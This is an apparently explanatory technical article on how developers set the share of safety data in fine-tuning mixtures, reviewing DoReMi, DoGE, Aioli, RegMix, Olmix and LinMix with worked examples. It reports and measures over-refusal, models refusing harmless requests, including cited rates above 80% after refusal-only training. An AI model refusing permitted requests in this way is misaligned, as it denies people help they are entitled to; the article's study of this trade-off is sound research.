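# Data-Mixture Optimization for Safety Data in Fine-Tuning

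## The fine-tuning mixture and the place of safety data in it

Data-mixture optimization means choosing how much of each kind of data to train a model on. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually combine chat, mathematics and code with a smaller amount of safety data, which teaches the model how to answer harmful or borderline requests. The model may explain how to commit a crime if it is trained on too few safety examples, but too many may make it refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds.

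A mixture of 20,000 examples that includes 400 safety examples has a safety count of 400 and a safety share of 2%. Adding 400 more safety examples doubles the count and raises the share to 3.9% (800 of 20,400). Adding 20,000 mathematics problems instead leaves the count at 400 and halves the share to 1%. If the training budget caps the total at 20,000, each added safety example replaces a non-safety example, so a change in the model's behavior could come from the examples added or the examples removed.

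Experiments vary the number of safety examples and their share of the mixture in different ways, which makes the results easy to misread. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) kept 20,000 general examples constant and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, so count and share rose together (the share from 0.5% to 9.1%). *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept the count at 4,000 while increasing the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, so the share fell from 50% to 17%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that, during development of a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model, over-refusal nearly doubled when refusal examples were added without more general data, which reduced general data from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%. Restoring the proportion reversed most of the increase. The probe had only 34 benign prompts, so the size of the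 effect is uncertain.

The safety share also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), because refusals are often short. If the 400 safety answers average 60 tokens and the other 19,600 answers average 300, safety data is 2% of the examples and 0.4% of the response tokens. Studies of safety data mostly count examples, and "safety share" without a qualifier means a share of examples.

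### Where safety data enters training

Pretraining comes first: the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, SFT minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G \cup S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in G \cup S} \; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

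where $G$ is the set of general examples, $S$ is the safety data, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next token. The formula follows the account of safety training in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), and the telling part is the plain union $G \cup S$. No term in the loss singles out refusal. How hard training pushes towards refusing depends on how many examples contain a refusal, how long those refusals are and which prompts they answer.

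Direct preference optimization (DPO), which often follows SFT, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the response labeled "preferred" relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used 10,000 pairs with harmful prompts and 10,000 with benign ones. The harmful pairs rank a refusal above a harmful completion. For the benign pairs, they tried ranking a helpful answer above a refusal and, separately, ranking one helpful answer above another.

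*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the proportions in a large recipe for a family of open models. Safety prompts supply 89,642 of the 2,268,468 SFT examples (4.0%) for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts (5.9%) in its DPO set. Research mixtures can differ greatly from this. The default SFT set in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has 10,000 records, half of them safety prompts, and the experimenters also trained on sets with no safety prompts and sets with only safety prompts as stress tests.

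The most familiar type of safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals, and checked the results by hand. They also rewrote the questions as commands, for example changing a question about how to break into a house into a request for a step-by-step guide.

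Other safety examples pair a borderline request with a helpful answer. XSTest, a test suite of such requests, includes "Where can I shoot a photo?", which is harmless but shares a verb with a violent request. A training example on the same pattern would answer the question. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that contrastive prompts of this type helped to keep the Tülu 3 models from refusing safe requests. Many published datasets contain both kinds of example. WildGuardMix, one of the sources of Olmo 3's safety data, has harmful and benign prompts, some worded directly and some worded adversarially to disguise the request, and its responses include both refusals and compliances (*WildGuard*, 2024). The 4% of Olmo 3's mixture that is safety data therefore includes compliances as well as refusals.

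### Refusal, compliance and over-refusal

Harmful-prompt refusal is the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. Harmful compliance is the rate at which it gives harmful help. Over-refusal is the rate at which it refuses requests it should answer.

A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message has a perfect harmful-prompt refusal rate and no harmful compliance, but it is useless, and only its 100% over-refusal rate shows this. Real models can come close. When Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models on refusals alone, three of them passed 80% over-refusal within ten training steps. *Olmo 3* reports that K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter comparison model, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded requests, but answered only 5.7% of the benign ones. The same model scored 87.9% on XSTest, whose prompts are not adversarially disguised,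 so an over-refusal rate depends heavily on which benign requests the tester picks.

The rate of harmful compliance can be lower than one minus the refusal rate, because some responses neither refuse nor help, as when a weak model misunderstands a request for a weapon. Zbib and colleagues had people read a sample of responses, including 44 replies to harmful prompts that did not effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful or enabling, nine mixed a refusal with leaked content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user somewhere safe. Benchmarks differ in which rate they measure. Olmo 3's developers scored HarmBench by whether the output is safe and the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak test by whether the model refuses, using the same classifier for both.

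Zbib and colleagues combine the two refusal rates into an operating point $(B, H)$, where $B$ is over-refusal on benign prompts and $H$ is refusal on harmful prompts. One point dominates another if it has a lower $B$ or a higher $H$ and is no worse on the other rate. Often neither point dominates. In their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO after SFT lowered $B$ from 18.6% to 13.7% but also lowered $H$ from 92.4% to 89.5%. Which point is better depends on what the model is for. They chose the lowest $B$ among candidates with $H$ of at least 90%, a threshold they describe as illustrative.

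All of these rates depend on a judge, usually another language model, that labels each response. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), one judge was 98% accurate on 120 examples of refusal and compliance but agreed only moderately with human readers on responses to benign prompts that look harmful. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. The widely used WildGuard classifier reached 0.60, and a stricter custom judge reached 0.81. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from their judges.

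### The optimization problem

Suppose the training data falls into $K$ domains, where a domain is any source or category that receives its own weight. The mixture weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the proportions in which the domains enter training. They are non-negative and sum to one, which places them on what mathematicians call the probability simplex, $\Delta^K$. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state the problem for SFT in a form that covers most of the field:

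$$\min_{w \in \Delta^K} \; J\big(\theta^*(N, w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(N, w) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, \mathcal{D}_{N,w})$$

Here $N$ is the total amount of data, which they count in tokens. $\mathcal{D}_{N,w}$ is a training set of that size with proportions $w$, and $J$ is a metric computed for the trained model on validation data. If $N$ is measured in examples instead, the number of safety examples is $w_{\text{safety}} N$, so a search over $w$ at constant $N$ changes the share and number of safety examples together and cannot separate their effects.

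Choosing the mixture weights $w$ is a bilevel problem, because the value $J$ of the outer choice depends on the solution to an inner problem, training the model. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats the map from $w$ to $J$ as a black box. To find $J$ for a given mixture, a developer has to train a model on that mixture and test it.

Trying every mixture is impractical. If each weight must be a multiple of $1/m$, there are $\binom{m+K-1}{K-1}$ possible mixtures of $K$ domains, including those that leave some domains out.

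| Domains | Mixtures in steps of 10% | Mixtures in steps of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 3 | 66 | 1,326 |
| 4 | 286 | 23,426 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 3,478,761 |
| 8 | 19,448 | 264,385,836 |

Olmo 3's SFT data has six broad categories. Testing every mixture of six domains in steps of 10% would take one machine 125 days at one hour per run. Those steps are also too coarse for safety data, because they go from 0% to 10% and skip both the 2% in the opening example and the 4% in Olmo 3. Search methods avoid most of these runs by using small trial models or fitted formulas, though the savings vary. In an SFT experiment on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, *FastMix* (2026) reports 2.2 GPU-hours for its own search and about 116 for RegMix, which fits a regression to trial runs.

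As Xu and colleagues point out, a better optimizer cannot recover distinctions that the division into domains has erased. If a developer puts refusals and helpful answers to borderline requests into one "safety" domain, no choice of weights will change the balance between them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) kept the two separate. It crossed three sizes of the refusal set with five sizes of the over-refusal set, trained a model for each of the fifteen combinations, and settled on 1,200 examples in each set. A grid is still practical with two quantities and small datasets.

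### Validation loss and sampled behavior

Any measure can serve as $J$, but most mixture methods use validation loss, which measures how improbable each token of a held-out reference answer is under the model, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Li and colleagues sum this loss over all domains. Loss takes little compute, needs no judge, and usually changes smoothly as the weights change. The methods compared in *FastMix* instead chose mixtures using scores on mathematics benchmarks.

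Safety tests score responses that the model writes itself, one token at a time, with each token conditioned on what it has already written. A judge labels each response, and the labels give a rate over a limited set of prompts. For Olmo 3, the developers sampled responses with some randomness and averaged three runs. With the 250 benign prompts in WildJailbreak, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points when the true rate is 10%, so two mixtures that differ by less than that are hard to tell apart.

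Loss and behavior can rank two models in opposite orders. In an invented example, a reference refusal has 50 tokens, and the first token settles whether the model refuses. Model A gives every token a probability of 0.9. Model B gives the first token 0.4 and the other 49 tokens 0.92. The average loss per token is 0.105 for A and 0.100 for B, so a search that minimizes loss picks B, even though A opens with a refusal 90% of the time and B only 40%. The mechanism is general, because the average gives the token that decides the refusal the same weight as each token after it. Loss can also be high when the behavior is right, as when a model refuses firmly but in different words from the reference. A validation set made up only of refusals contains no benign prompts, so loss on it cannot measure over-refusal.

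More general work on language models supports this caution. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) treats cross-entropy, the loss used in SFT, as a predictive loss that does not guarantee anything about the quantity that matters at deployment. Models also accumulate errors as they generate, according to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), and a loss computed on correct preceding text does not expose them to their own mistakes. A worst-case bound in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) allows a model to have small cross-entropy and still produce poorly controlled output. In the experiments in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), reinforcement learning improved task performance while validation cross-entropy got worse. These results do not concern refusal, and loss can still be a useful guide. Li and colleagues reweighted popular SFT collections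 to lower the loss and found that downstream performance also improved.

Their controlled experiments covered instruction following, mathematics and code, but not safety. *AutoMixAlign* (2025), which presents a mixing method for preference training, includes harmlessness as a task. In its experiments, a model trained only on safety preferences scored perfectly on Toxigen, a test of toxic text, but became less helpful.

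A mixture method has to generalize from the mixtures it tried to those it did not, and often from a small model to a large one. When the target is refusal, it may also have to predict behavior from loss, and account for two rates that trade off against each other instead of one. Whether methods built for the easier case still work here is an open question, and most of the controlled evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters.

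## Setting mixture weights with a small proxy model

A proxy model is a small or briefly trained model that a developer uses to choose mixture weights for a larger run. Some methods train many proxies on random mixtures and fit a regression that predicts performance from the weights. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) examines this practice. DoReMi (2023) and DoGE (2023) need only one or two small models because they adjust the weights at every step of a single proxy's training. Aioli (2024) uses no proxy and adjusts the weights during the target run. DoReMi, DoGE and Aioli were all built for pretraining, with domains such as web text, books and code.

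### DoReMi: weights from excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some default mixture. Its loss on a piece of text shows how well a model of that size can learn to predict text of that kind. They then train a proxy model of the same size from scratch, drawing from every domain with equal probability. At each step $t$ they compare the two models token by token and compute a clipped excess loss for each domain $i$:

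$$e_{t,i} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy}}(j)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(j),\,0\}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens from domain $i$ in the batch, and $\ell(j)$ is a model's loss on token $j$. Because of the clipping at zero, a domain can keep a positive excess loss even after the proxy matches the reference on average. For example, if the proxy's loss is 0.1 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.1 lower on the next, the plain average of the differences is zero but the clipped average is 0.05.

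The weights then change by multiplication:

$$\tilde w_{t,i} = w_{t-1,i}\,\exp(\eta\, e_{t,i}), \qquad w_{t,i} = (1-c)\,\frac{\tilde w_{t,i}}{\sum_{k}\tilde w_{t,k}} + \frac{c}{K}$$

All the experiments used a step size $\eta$ of 1 and a smoothing constant $c$ of 0.001, and neither was tuned extensively. Smoothing mixes in a little of the uniform distribution, so no weight can fall below $c/K$. With three domains that floor is 0.033%, or about seven examples in a mixture of 20,000, which is too low to protect a safety domain in practice.

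After each change of domain weights, the proxy takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss, so training concentrates on the domains where its loss most exceeds the reference model's. This procedure approximately solves a minimax problem, in which the goal is to minimize the largest excess loss across domains. After training, Xie and colleagues discard the proxy and average the domain weights over all steps. They then sample a new dataset in those proportions and train the large model on it in the usual way.

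DoReMi used two 280-million-parameter models to set the weights of the 22 domains in The Pile for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one. The large model reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps and finished 6.5 percentage points ahead on average over five tasks. The share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, and that of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell on all 22 domains, including the 13 whose weights were reduced.

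The DoReMi paper hypothesizes that very predictable text takes few examples to learn and very noisy text contains little to learn, so weight can move from both to the text in between. A simulation in its appendix has three domains over a three-token vocabulary: one always produces the same token, one is uniformly random, and one is in between. DoReMi gave them weights of 0.39, 0 and 0.61, respectively. The random domain got no weight because the model's initial predictions already matched its uniform distribution.

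### What the update does with refusals

An invented mixture of mathematics, chat and refusals starts with equal weights. Suppose the excess losses stay at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, with a step size of 1 and no smoothing. After ten updates the weights are in the ratio $e^{3} : e^{2} : e^{0.2}$, or 20.1 : 7.4 : 1.2, which rescales to 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. Now suppose the excess loss on refusals is 0.50 instead.

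| | Mathematics | Chat | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal excess loss 0.02: weights after ten updates | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Refusal excess loss 0.02: average over the ten | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Refusal excess loss 0.50: weights after ten updates | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Refusal excess loss 0.50: average over the ten | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

DoReMi returns the average weights, so the safety share would be 14% in one case and 64% in the other. In a real run, the excess losses would change as the proxy learned. A domain's excess loss would usually shrink as its weight grew, which would slow the weight's growth.

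The weight on refusals depends on how much the proxy could still reduce its loss on the safety text, not on its refusal rate. A proxy might refuse every harmful request in its own words and still have an excess loss of 0.50, because the reference model has learned the particular wording of the safety set. Excess loss can also be low when the proxy refuses too rarely. If the two models differ only on the first token of a 50-token refusal, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.9 and the proxy 0.4, the excess loss is only 0.016. This is close to the low value in the example, yet the proxy would open with a refusal less than half as often as the reference.

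DoReMi sets weights using excess loss, the difference between the proxy model's loss and a reference model's. For refusals, the size of that difference depends on the two models and on how varied the refusals are, so the stock phrases in many refusals aren't enough to show that DoReMi would give them little weight. Testing this would require logging the excess loss on refusals throughout a proxy run, separately for the opening tokens and the rest, and doing the same for helpful answers to borderline requests. It would also require sampling responses from the proxy during the run to measure harmful-prompt refusal and over-refusal. The weights would reflect behavior only if the excess losses tracked those two rates.

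### DoGE: weights from gradient alignment

In *DoGE*, Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) object to relying on a reference model because the weights then depend on how well that model was trained, and because matching it is a different goal from lowering the average validation loss. They also note that one cannot use excess loss to target a domain that is missing from the training data. When they trained DoReMi's small models for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000, the weights moved by an average of 0.08 per domain, a large change given that the average weight across the seven domains is 0.14.

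DoGE needs one proxy and no reference. A domain's gradient is the direction in parameter space in which its loss rises fastest, and training steps against it. If two domains have gradients that point the same way, a step that helps one also helps the other. Fan and colleagues score domain $j$ by the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all the domains' gradients:

$$W_j = \Big\langle \nabla L_j,\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla L_i \Big\rangle$$

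One training step of size $\eta$ lowers the total loss by approximately $\eta\sum_j w_j W_j$, so weight is most useful on domains where $W_j$ is large. The method multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta W_j/\mu)$, where $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move, then rescales the weights and averages them over the run, as DoReMi does. The total loss includes domain $j$'s own loss, so $W_j$ rises both when the domain helps the others and when its own gradient is still large.

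An invented example shows how a conflict between refusals and other data would affect the weights. The gradients are $(1, 0)$ for mathematics, $(0.8, 0.6)$ for chat and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for refusals, all of length 1. The refusal gradient has inner products of −0.6 with mathematics, 0 with chat and 1 with itself, which sum to a score of 0.4. Mathematics scores 1.2 and chat 1.8. Starting from equal weights, with $\eta/\mu = 1$, one update changes the weights to 0.31 for mathematics, 0.56 for chat and 0.14 for refusals.

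Fan and colleagues also describe a version that uses the gradient of a chosen target domain instead of the sum. If the target is a held-out set of refusals with the same gradient as the refusals in training, the scores become −0.6, 0 and 1, and the weights become 0.13, 0.23 and 0.64. Changing the target therefore raises the safety share after one step from 14% to 64%. A target set could also include helpful answers to borderline requests, and some later bilevel methods put a safety loss in the outer problem, but the target would still be a loss rather than a refusal rate.

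In the main experiment, an 82-million-parameter proxy set the weights for models of up to 684 million parameters on SlimPajama, a corpus with seven domains. On five of the seven domains, the largest model had lower perplexity than both the uniform-weight model and the DoReMi model when DoReMi's small models were trained for the same number of steps as the proxy. It also scored 1.7 percentage points higher than the uniform-weight model on average across six reasoning tasks.

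### Aioli: estimating the effects during the target run

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, show that DoReMi and DoGE can both be derived from a linear mixing law, a formula for how the validation losses respond to the weights over a short stretch of training:

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^{t} - \sum_{j=1}^{K} A_{ij}^{t}\, w_j^{t}$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is how much training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$. (DoReMi and DoGE also have a scaling factor in front of the sum.) DoGE fills the matrix with inner products of gradients. DoReMi's matrix is zero off the diagonal, which assumes that data from one domain doesn't affect the others. That assumption is hard to accept for safety data, because training on refusals can make a model worse at answering harmless requests.

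Aioli estimates the matrix $A$ from the target run itself, so it needs no extra training runs, but it does require repeated evaluation on validation data. Chen and colleagues divide training into rounds. For part of each round, they train for short intervals on mixtures that each consist almost entirely of one domain, in shuffled order, and record how the validation loss changes on every domain. They average the changes over the intervals and solve a system of linear equations to get $A$. They then multiply each weight $w_j$ by $\exp(\eta\sum_i A_{ij})$, using a normalized $A$, rescale the weights, and train on the new mixture for the rest of the round.

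A fine-tuning run has few steps to spare for these measurements. One pass over 20,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 313 steps, whereas the shortest runs in the Aioli experiments had 5,000. The intervals of nearly pure refusals are also a risk, because over-refusal rose quickly when Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone. The intervals on other domains might reverse a similar rise, but until then the method would be estimating $A$ on a model whose behavior its own measurements had changed.

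### Comparisons with uniform weights

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with stratified sampling, which gives every domain the same weight and takes no extra compute. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama domains. The table also includes grid search, Data Mixing Laws (a regression method) and Skill-It, which trains one model per domain to learn how the domains affect each other. Negative numbers are improvements in average test perplexity over stratified sampling. Perplexity under stratified sampling ranged from 16.5 to 47.2.

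| Method | Settings where it beat stratified sampling | Best result | Worst result | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 | 10 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 | one per domain |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | 0 |

The linear law fitted well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.947, so the problem was the values that the methods used for $A$. Methods whose matrix was closer to the one that best fitted the observed losses tended to improve more on stratified sampling, though the relationship was moderate ($R^2$ = 0.49). The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoReMi, which targets the worst domain's excess loss rather than average perplexity. The methods also did badly when they had to learn the weights on shortened runs.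 In that setting, on the full seven-domain corpus, DoReMi reached a perplexity of 28.8 and Data Mixing Laws 37.7, compared with 26.4 for stratified sampling.

Simple rules also did well in larger experiments. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) re-implemented nine baselines, including three versions of DoReMi with different reference mixtures, and trained models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. The best baseline was UniMax, which keeps the weights as equal as possible while limiting how often any domain repeats. Near-uniform mixtures without a repetition limit did well when data was plentiful but poorly when small domains had to repeat many times.

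Results in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) are more favorable to DoReMi. In three sets of runs, DoReMi averaged 41.7, 41.6 and 35.4 over nine benchmarks, compared with 40.9, 41.5 and 33.3 for uniform weights and 40.5, 41.1 and 33.5 for DoGE. DoReMi's largest gain over uniform weights, 2.1 points, comes entirely from one benchmark, where it scored 52.4 and uniform weights scored 32.6. On the other eight, their averages were about the same. A survey from the same month, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), describes broad comparisons of existing methods as very difficult. Together, these results give little reason to expect a proxy method to beat equal weights reliably, even on the losses and benchmarks it was designed for.

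Equal weights are a poor fallback for safety data. Across Olmo 3's six SFT categories, they would raise the safety share from 4% to 17%. Repetition would also be a problem, since a safety set of 2,000 examples would have to repeat more than three times to fill a third of a 20,000-example mixture. As Xu and colleagues argue, evidence that a method works under one objective does not establish that it works under another, so perplexity and benchmark scores do not show how well any of these methods would perform on refusal.

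### Different starting points in fine-tuning

In DoReMi, the reference, proxy and main models all start from random parameters and train on the same corpus, so they differ mainly in size. In fine-tuning, the proxy and the target have usually been pretrained differently. For this reason, Li and colleagues doubt that mixture weights from a small proxy remain valid for a particular large model during supervised fine-tuning.

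A proxy run can give refusal data the wrong weight when the proxy and the target start from different losses. Suppose that fine-tuning can bring either model's loss on a refusal set down to 0.8. A small proxy that has seen few chatbot conversations starts at 2.0, so its loss can fall by 1.2. A larger target whose pretraining data included many such conversations starts at 0.9, so its loss can fall by only 0.1. The proxy run would give refusals a large weight even though the target can improve little on them. If the starting losses were reversed, the weight would be too small.

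Li and colleagues fit their mixing law to short runs of the model they want to tune instead of using a smaller proxy. They found that the best weights were similar for models of the same family, which suggests that a smaller model from the target's family is a more reliable proxy than an unrelated model. The best weights also depended on the data budget. Xie and colleagues saw a related effect in DoReMi, where some domains had very high weights early in a 200,000-step run but lost them within the first 50,000 steps. Averaging the weights over a few hundred fine-tuning steps could mostly capture such early swings.

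A reference model trained for several passes on a small safety set, such as 400 refusals, may partly memorize it, which lowers the model's loss and inflates the proxy's excess loss. Computing excess loss on held-out refusals would avoid this. Xie and colleagues cut their text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, so each weight was a share of both examples and tokens. Fine-tuning examples vary in length, so the two shares differ, and the developer has to decide which one the weight controls.

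*AutoMixAlign* adapts excess loss to DPO and removes the mismatch in starting points. It first trains a specialist model on each task's preference pairs and records the specialist's loss on every pair. The tasks include helpfulness, harmlessness and coding. It then trains one general model, shifting weight during training towards the task with the largest clipped excess loss over its specialist. One version reweights the loss, and another changes how often each task is sampled. Average performance improved by up to 9.42% over uniform mixing.

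The specialist determines how much safety training is enough, because the clipped excess loss falls to zero once the general model matches the specialist on every pair. A specialist trained only on refusals isn't trained to stay helpful, so the general model may be able to match its loss only by over-refusing. The paper mentions that one specialist could learn two tasks together. For safety data, those could be refusing harmful requests and giving helpful answers to borderline ones.

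## Predicting results from mixture weights with fitted laws

DoReMi changes the weights while a proxy model trains. Other methods keep the weights constant within each run and compare the results of many runs. The developer samples a set of mixtures, trains a small model on each one and records how well it does. The developer then fits a mixing law to these weights and results, and uses it to predict the results of untried mixtures. An optimizer finds the weights with the best predicted result, and the developer trains the large model with those weights.

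The trial runs are independent, so they can all run at the same time. The recorded result can be any number measured on a finished model, such as a refusal rate, although most published laws predict a loss. The method also relies on the ranking of mixtures staying roughly the same as the model and the amount of data grow. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* calls this rank invariance, and Xu and colleagues consider the evidence for transfer across model scales to be limited.

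### The exponential law and RegMix

Data Mixing Laws, which Ye, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, predicts each loss with an exponential function of the weights. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, use this version of it:

$$\hat L_i(w) = c_i + \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{ij}\, w_j\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the part of loss $i$ that changing the weights cannot remove, and $a_{ij}$ measures how domain $j$'s weight affects the rest. Moving a share $s$ of the mixture from mathematics to refusals multiplies the removable part by $\exp((a_{i,\text{refusals}} - a_{i,\text{maths}})\,s)$. If the difference between the two coefficients is −10, moving two percentage points removes 18% of the removable part, and moving two more removes 18% of what is left. Each loss has $K+1$ unknowns, so a unique fit takes at least $K+1$ runs. The formula is convex, so a standard solver can find its exact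 minimum.

The formula has no term for model size, and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that the formula needs an extra dimension to extrapolate to larger models. Ye and colleagues trained proxies of four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures of seven domains. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that Data Mixing Laws uses about 100 times as much compute as its own method, which trains a single proxy.

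In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on a billion tokens each, using different mixtures of 17 domains from The Pile. They then fitted ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) and LightGBM (which adds up many small decision trees) to predict the validation loss on Pile-CC web pages. A fitted predictor can score a million new mixtures in under ten seconds, so the method tries a huge number of them. It then averages the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss, which gives some protection against any single prediction that is too optimistic.

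To test rank invariance, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. LightGBM, fitted to results from the small models, predicted the order of these 64 with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 (1 is a perfect match), and ridge regression reached 0.88. The mixture that RegMix chose gave a lower loss than any of the 64. Training all the small models took about 2% of the compute of one large run. Training more small models also helped more than training them for longer, since 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens predicted the order better than 128 trained on 0.8 billion.

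RegMix's sampling method would be a problem for safety data. It draws mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard source of random proportions that sum to one. The distribution's parameters are the domains' natural shares of the data multiplied by a number between 0.1 and 5. Liu and colleagues base them on the natural shares so that domains with little data do not get large weights. With a multiplier of 1 and a natural safety share of 2%, 91% of the sampled mixtures would have a safety share below 1%. Only about 4%, or about 22 of the 512 runs, would have a share between 1% and 10%, the range that includes Olmo 3's. Flattening the natural shares first, which Baniecki and colleagues list as RegMix's default, would give small domains more weight and improve coverage of that range.

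### Fewer runs and better-chosen mixtures

Chen, Murray and colleagues developed Olmix while preparing the pretraining data for Olmo 3. They noticed that each earlier method used its own type of regression, which was reported to fit well. When they compared several types on 24 domains, the best fit depended on the number of runs. A power law from the BiMix method fitted best with 25 runs, and the exponential law fitted best with 75 or more. LightGBM needed more than 118 runs to fit well. With 128 runs, the mixture chosen using the exponential law also produced the best 1-billion-parameter model.

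Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least $3(K+1)$ runs for $K$ domains. Under this rule, six domains need 21 runs, and RegMix's 17 domains would need 54. They also found that mixture rankings from 1-million-parameter proxies had a correlation of 0.73 with those from 1-billion-parameter models, while proxies of 15 million parameters or more reached about 0.89. RegMix's public code showed them that its "1M" models were closer to 15 million parameters, which would explain the apparent contradiction between the two papers.

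Olmix fits a separate law for each of its $n$ test tasks and then solves

$$\min_{w \in \Delta^K} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat L_i(w) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(w \,\|\, w^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j \le \frac{r N_j}{R}$$

The constraint limits repetition. $N_j$ is the number of tokens available in domain $j$, $R$ is the number of tokens in the final run, and $r$ is the maximum number of times any domain may repeat, usually 4. With $r = 4$, a developer with 400 safety examples could make them at most 8% of a 20,000-example run. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the natural proportions $w^0$. Adding it with $\lambda = 0.05$ worsened the predicted result but improved the actual 1-billion-parameter model. Chen, Murray and colleagues attribute this to errors in the fit and in the transfer from small models to large ones.

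That penalty is harder to justify for safety data, because its natural share depends on how many examples someone decided to write, whereas a web domain's natural share at least reflects how much of that text exists. A separate law for each task is more useful here. Separate laws fitted held-out mixtures better than one law for the average did (a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.87), and a developer could use them to predict over-refusal and refusal of harmful prompts separately before deciding how to trade one against the other.

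Olmix also has a shortcut for adding a new domain to an existing mixture. It freezes the relative weights of the old domains and searches only for the new domain's weight. For a developer who adds safety data to a finished mixture, this reduces the search to one number, the safety share. In a pretraining test with five rounds of changes, ending with 64 domains, the shortcut kept 95% of the gains of a full search and needed 74% fewer proxy runs. It works less well when the old and new domains affect the same tasks. Refusal data and ordinary chat data probably do, since both influence how a model answers harmless requests.

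LinMix, from Baniecki and colleagues, changes the trial mixtures so that a linear law is enough. For each run, the method goes through the domains in random order and gives each one its maximum allowed weight until the weights sum to one. The next run reverses the order, so domains missing from one run tend to appear in the other. In the basic version, the final mixture is easy to compute because it gives the most valuable domain its maximum weight, then the next most valuable, until the weights sum to one.

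With 288 domains, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on LinMix's mixture scored 51.1% on the ARC science questions, compared with 44.9% for RegMix and 43.5% for Olmix. With 24 domains, where every type of regression fitted well, the scores were much closer, at 51.0% for LinMix, 49.6% for RegMix and 48.6% for Olmix. Baniecki and colleagues trained each target model only once, so small gaps could be due to chance. They also found that a mixture chosen with a fitted law can do worse than the natural proportions. When they optimized the mixture for a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on RegMix's mixture scored 13.5%, compared with 21.4% for the natural proportions and 33.7% for LinMix's mixture.

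Fine-tuning mixtures have far fewer than 288 domains, so they would gain little from LinMix's main advantage. Under a linear law, the safety domain's weight would also be either zero or its cap in nearly every case, and the developer's choice of cap would then decide the safety share. Baniecki and colleagues offer a variant with diminishing returns that gives some weight to every domain of above-average value.

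Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, borrow from the statistics of recipes, where the ingredients must also add up to a whole. Their law adds a term for each pair of domains:

$$\hat L(w) = \sum_{i} \beta_i w_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, w_i w_j$$

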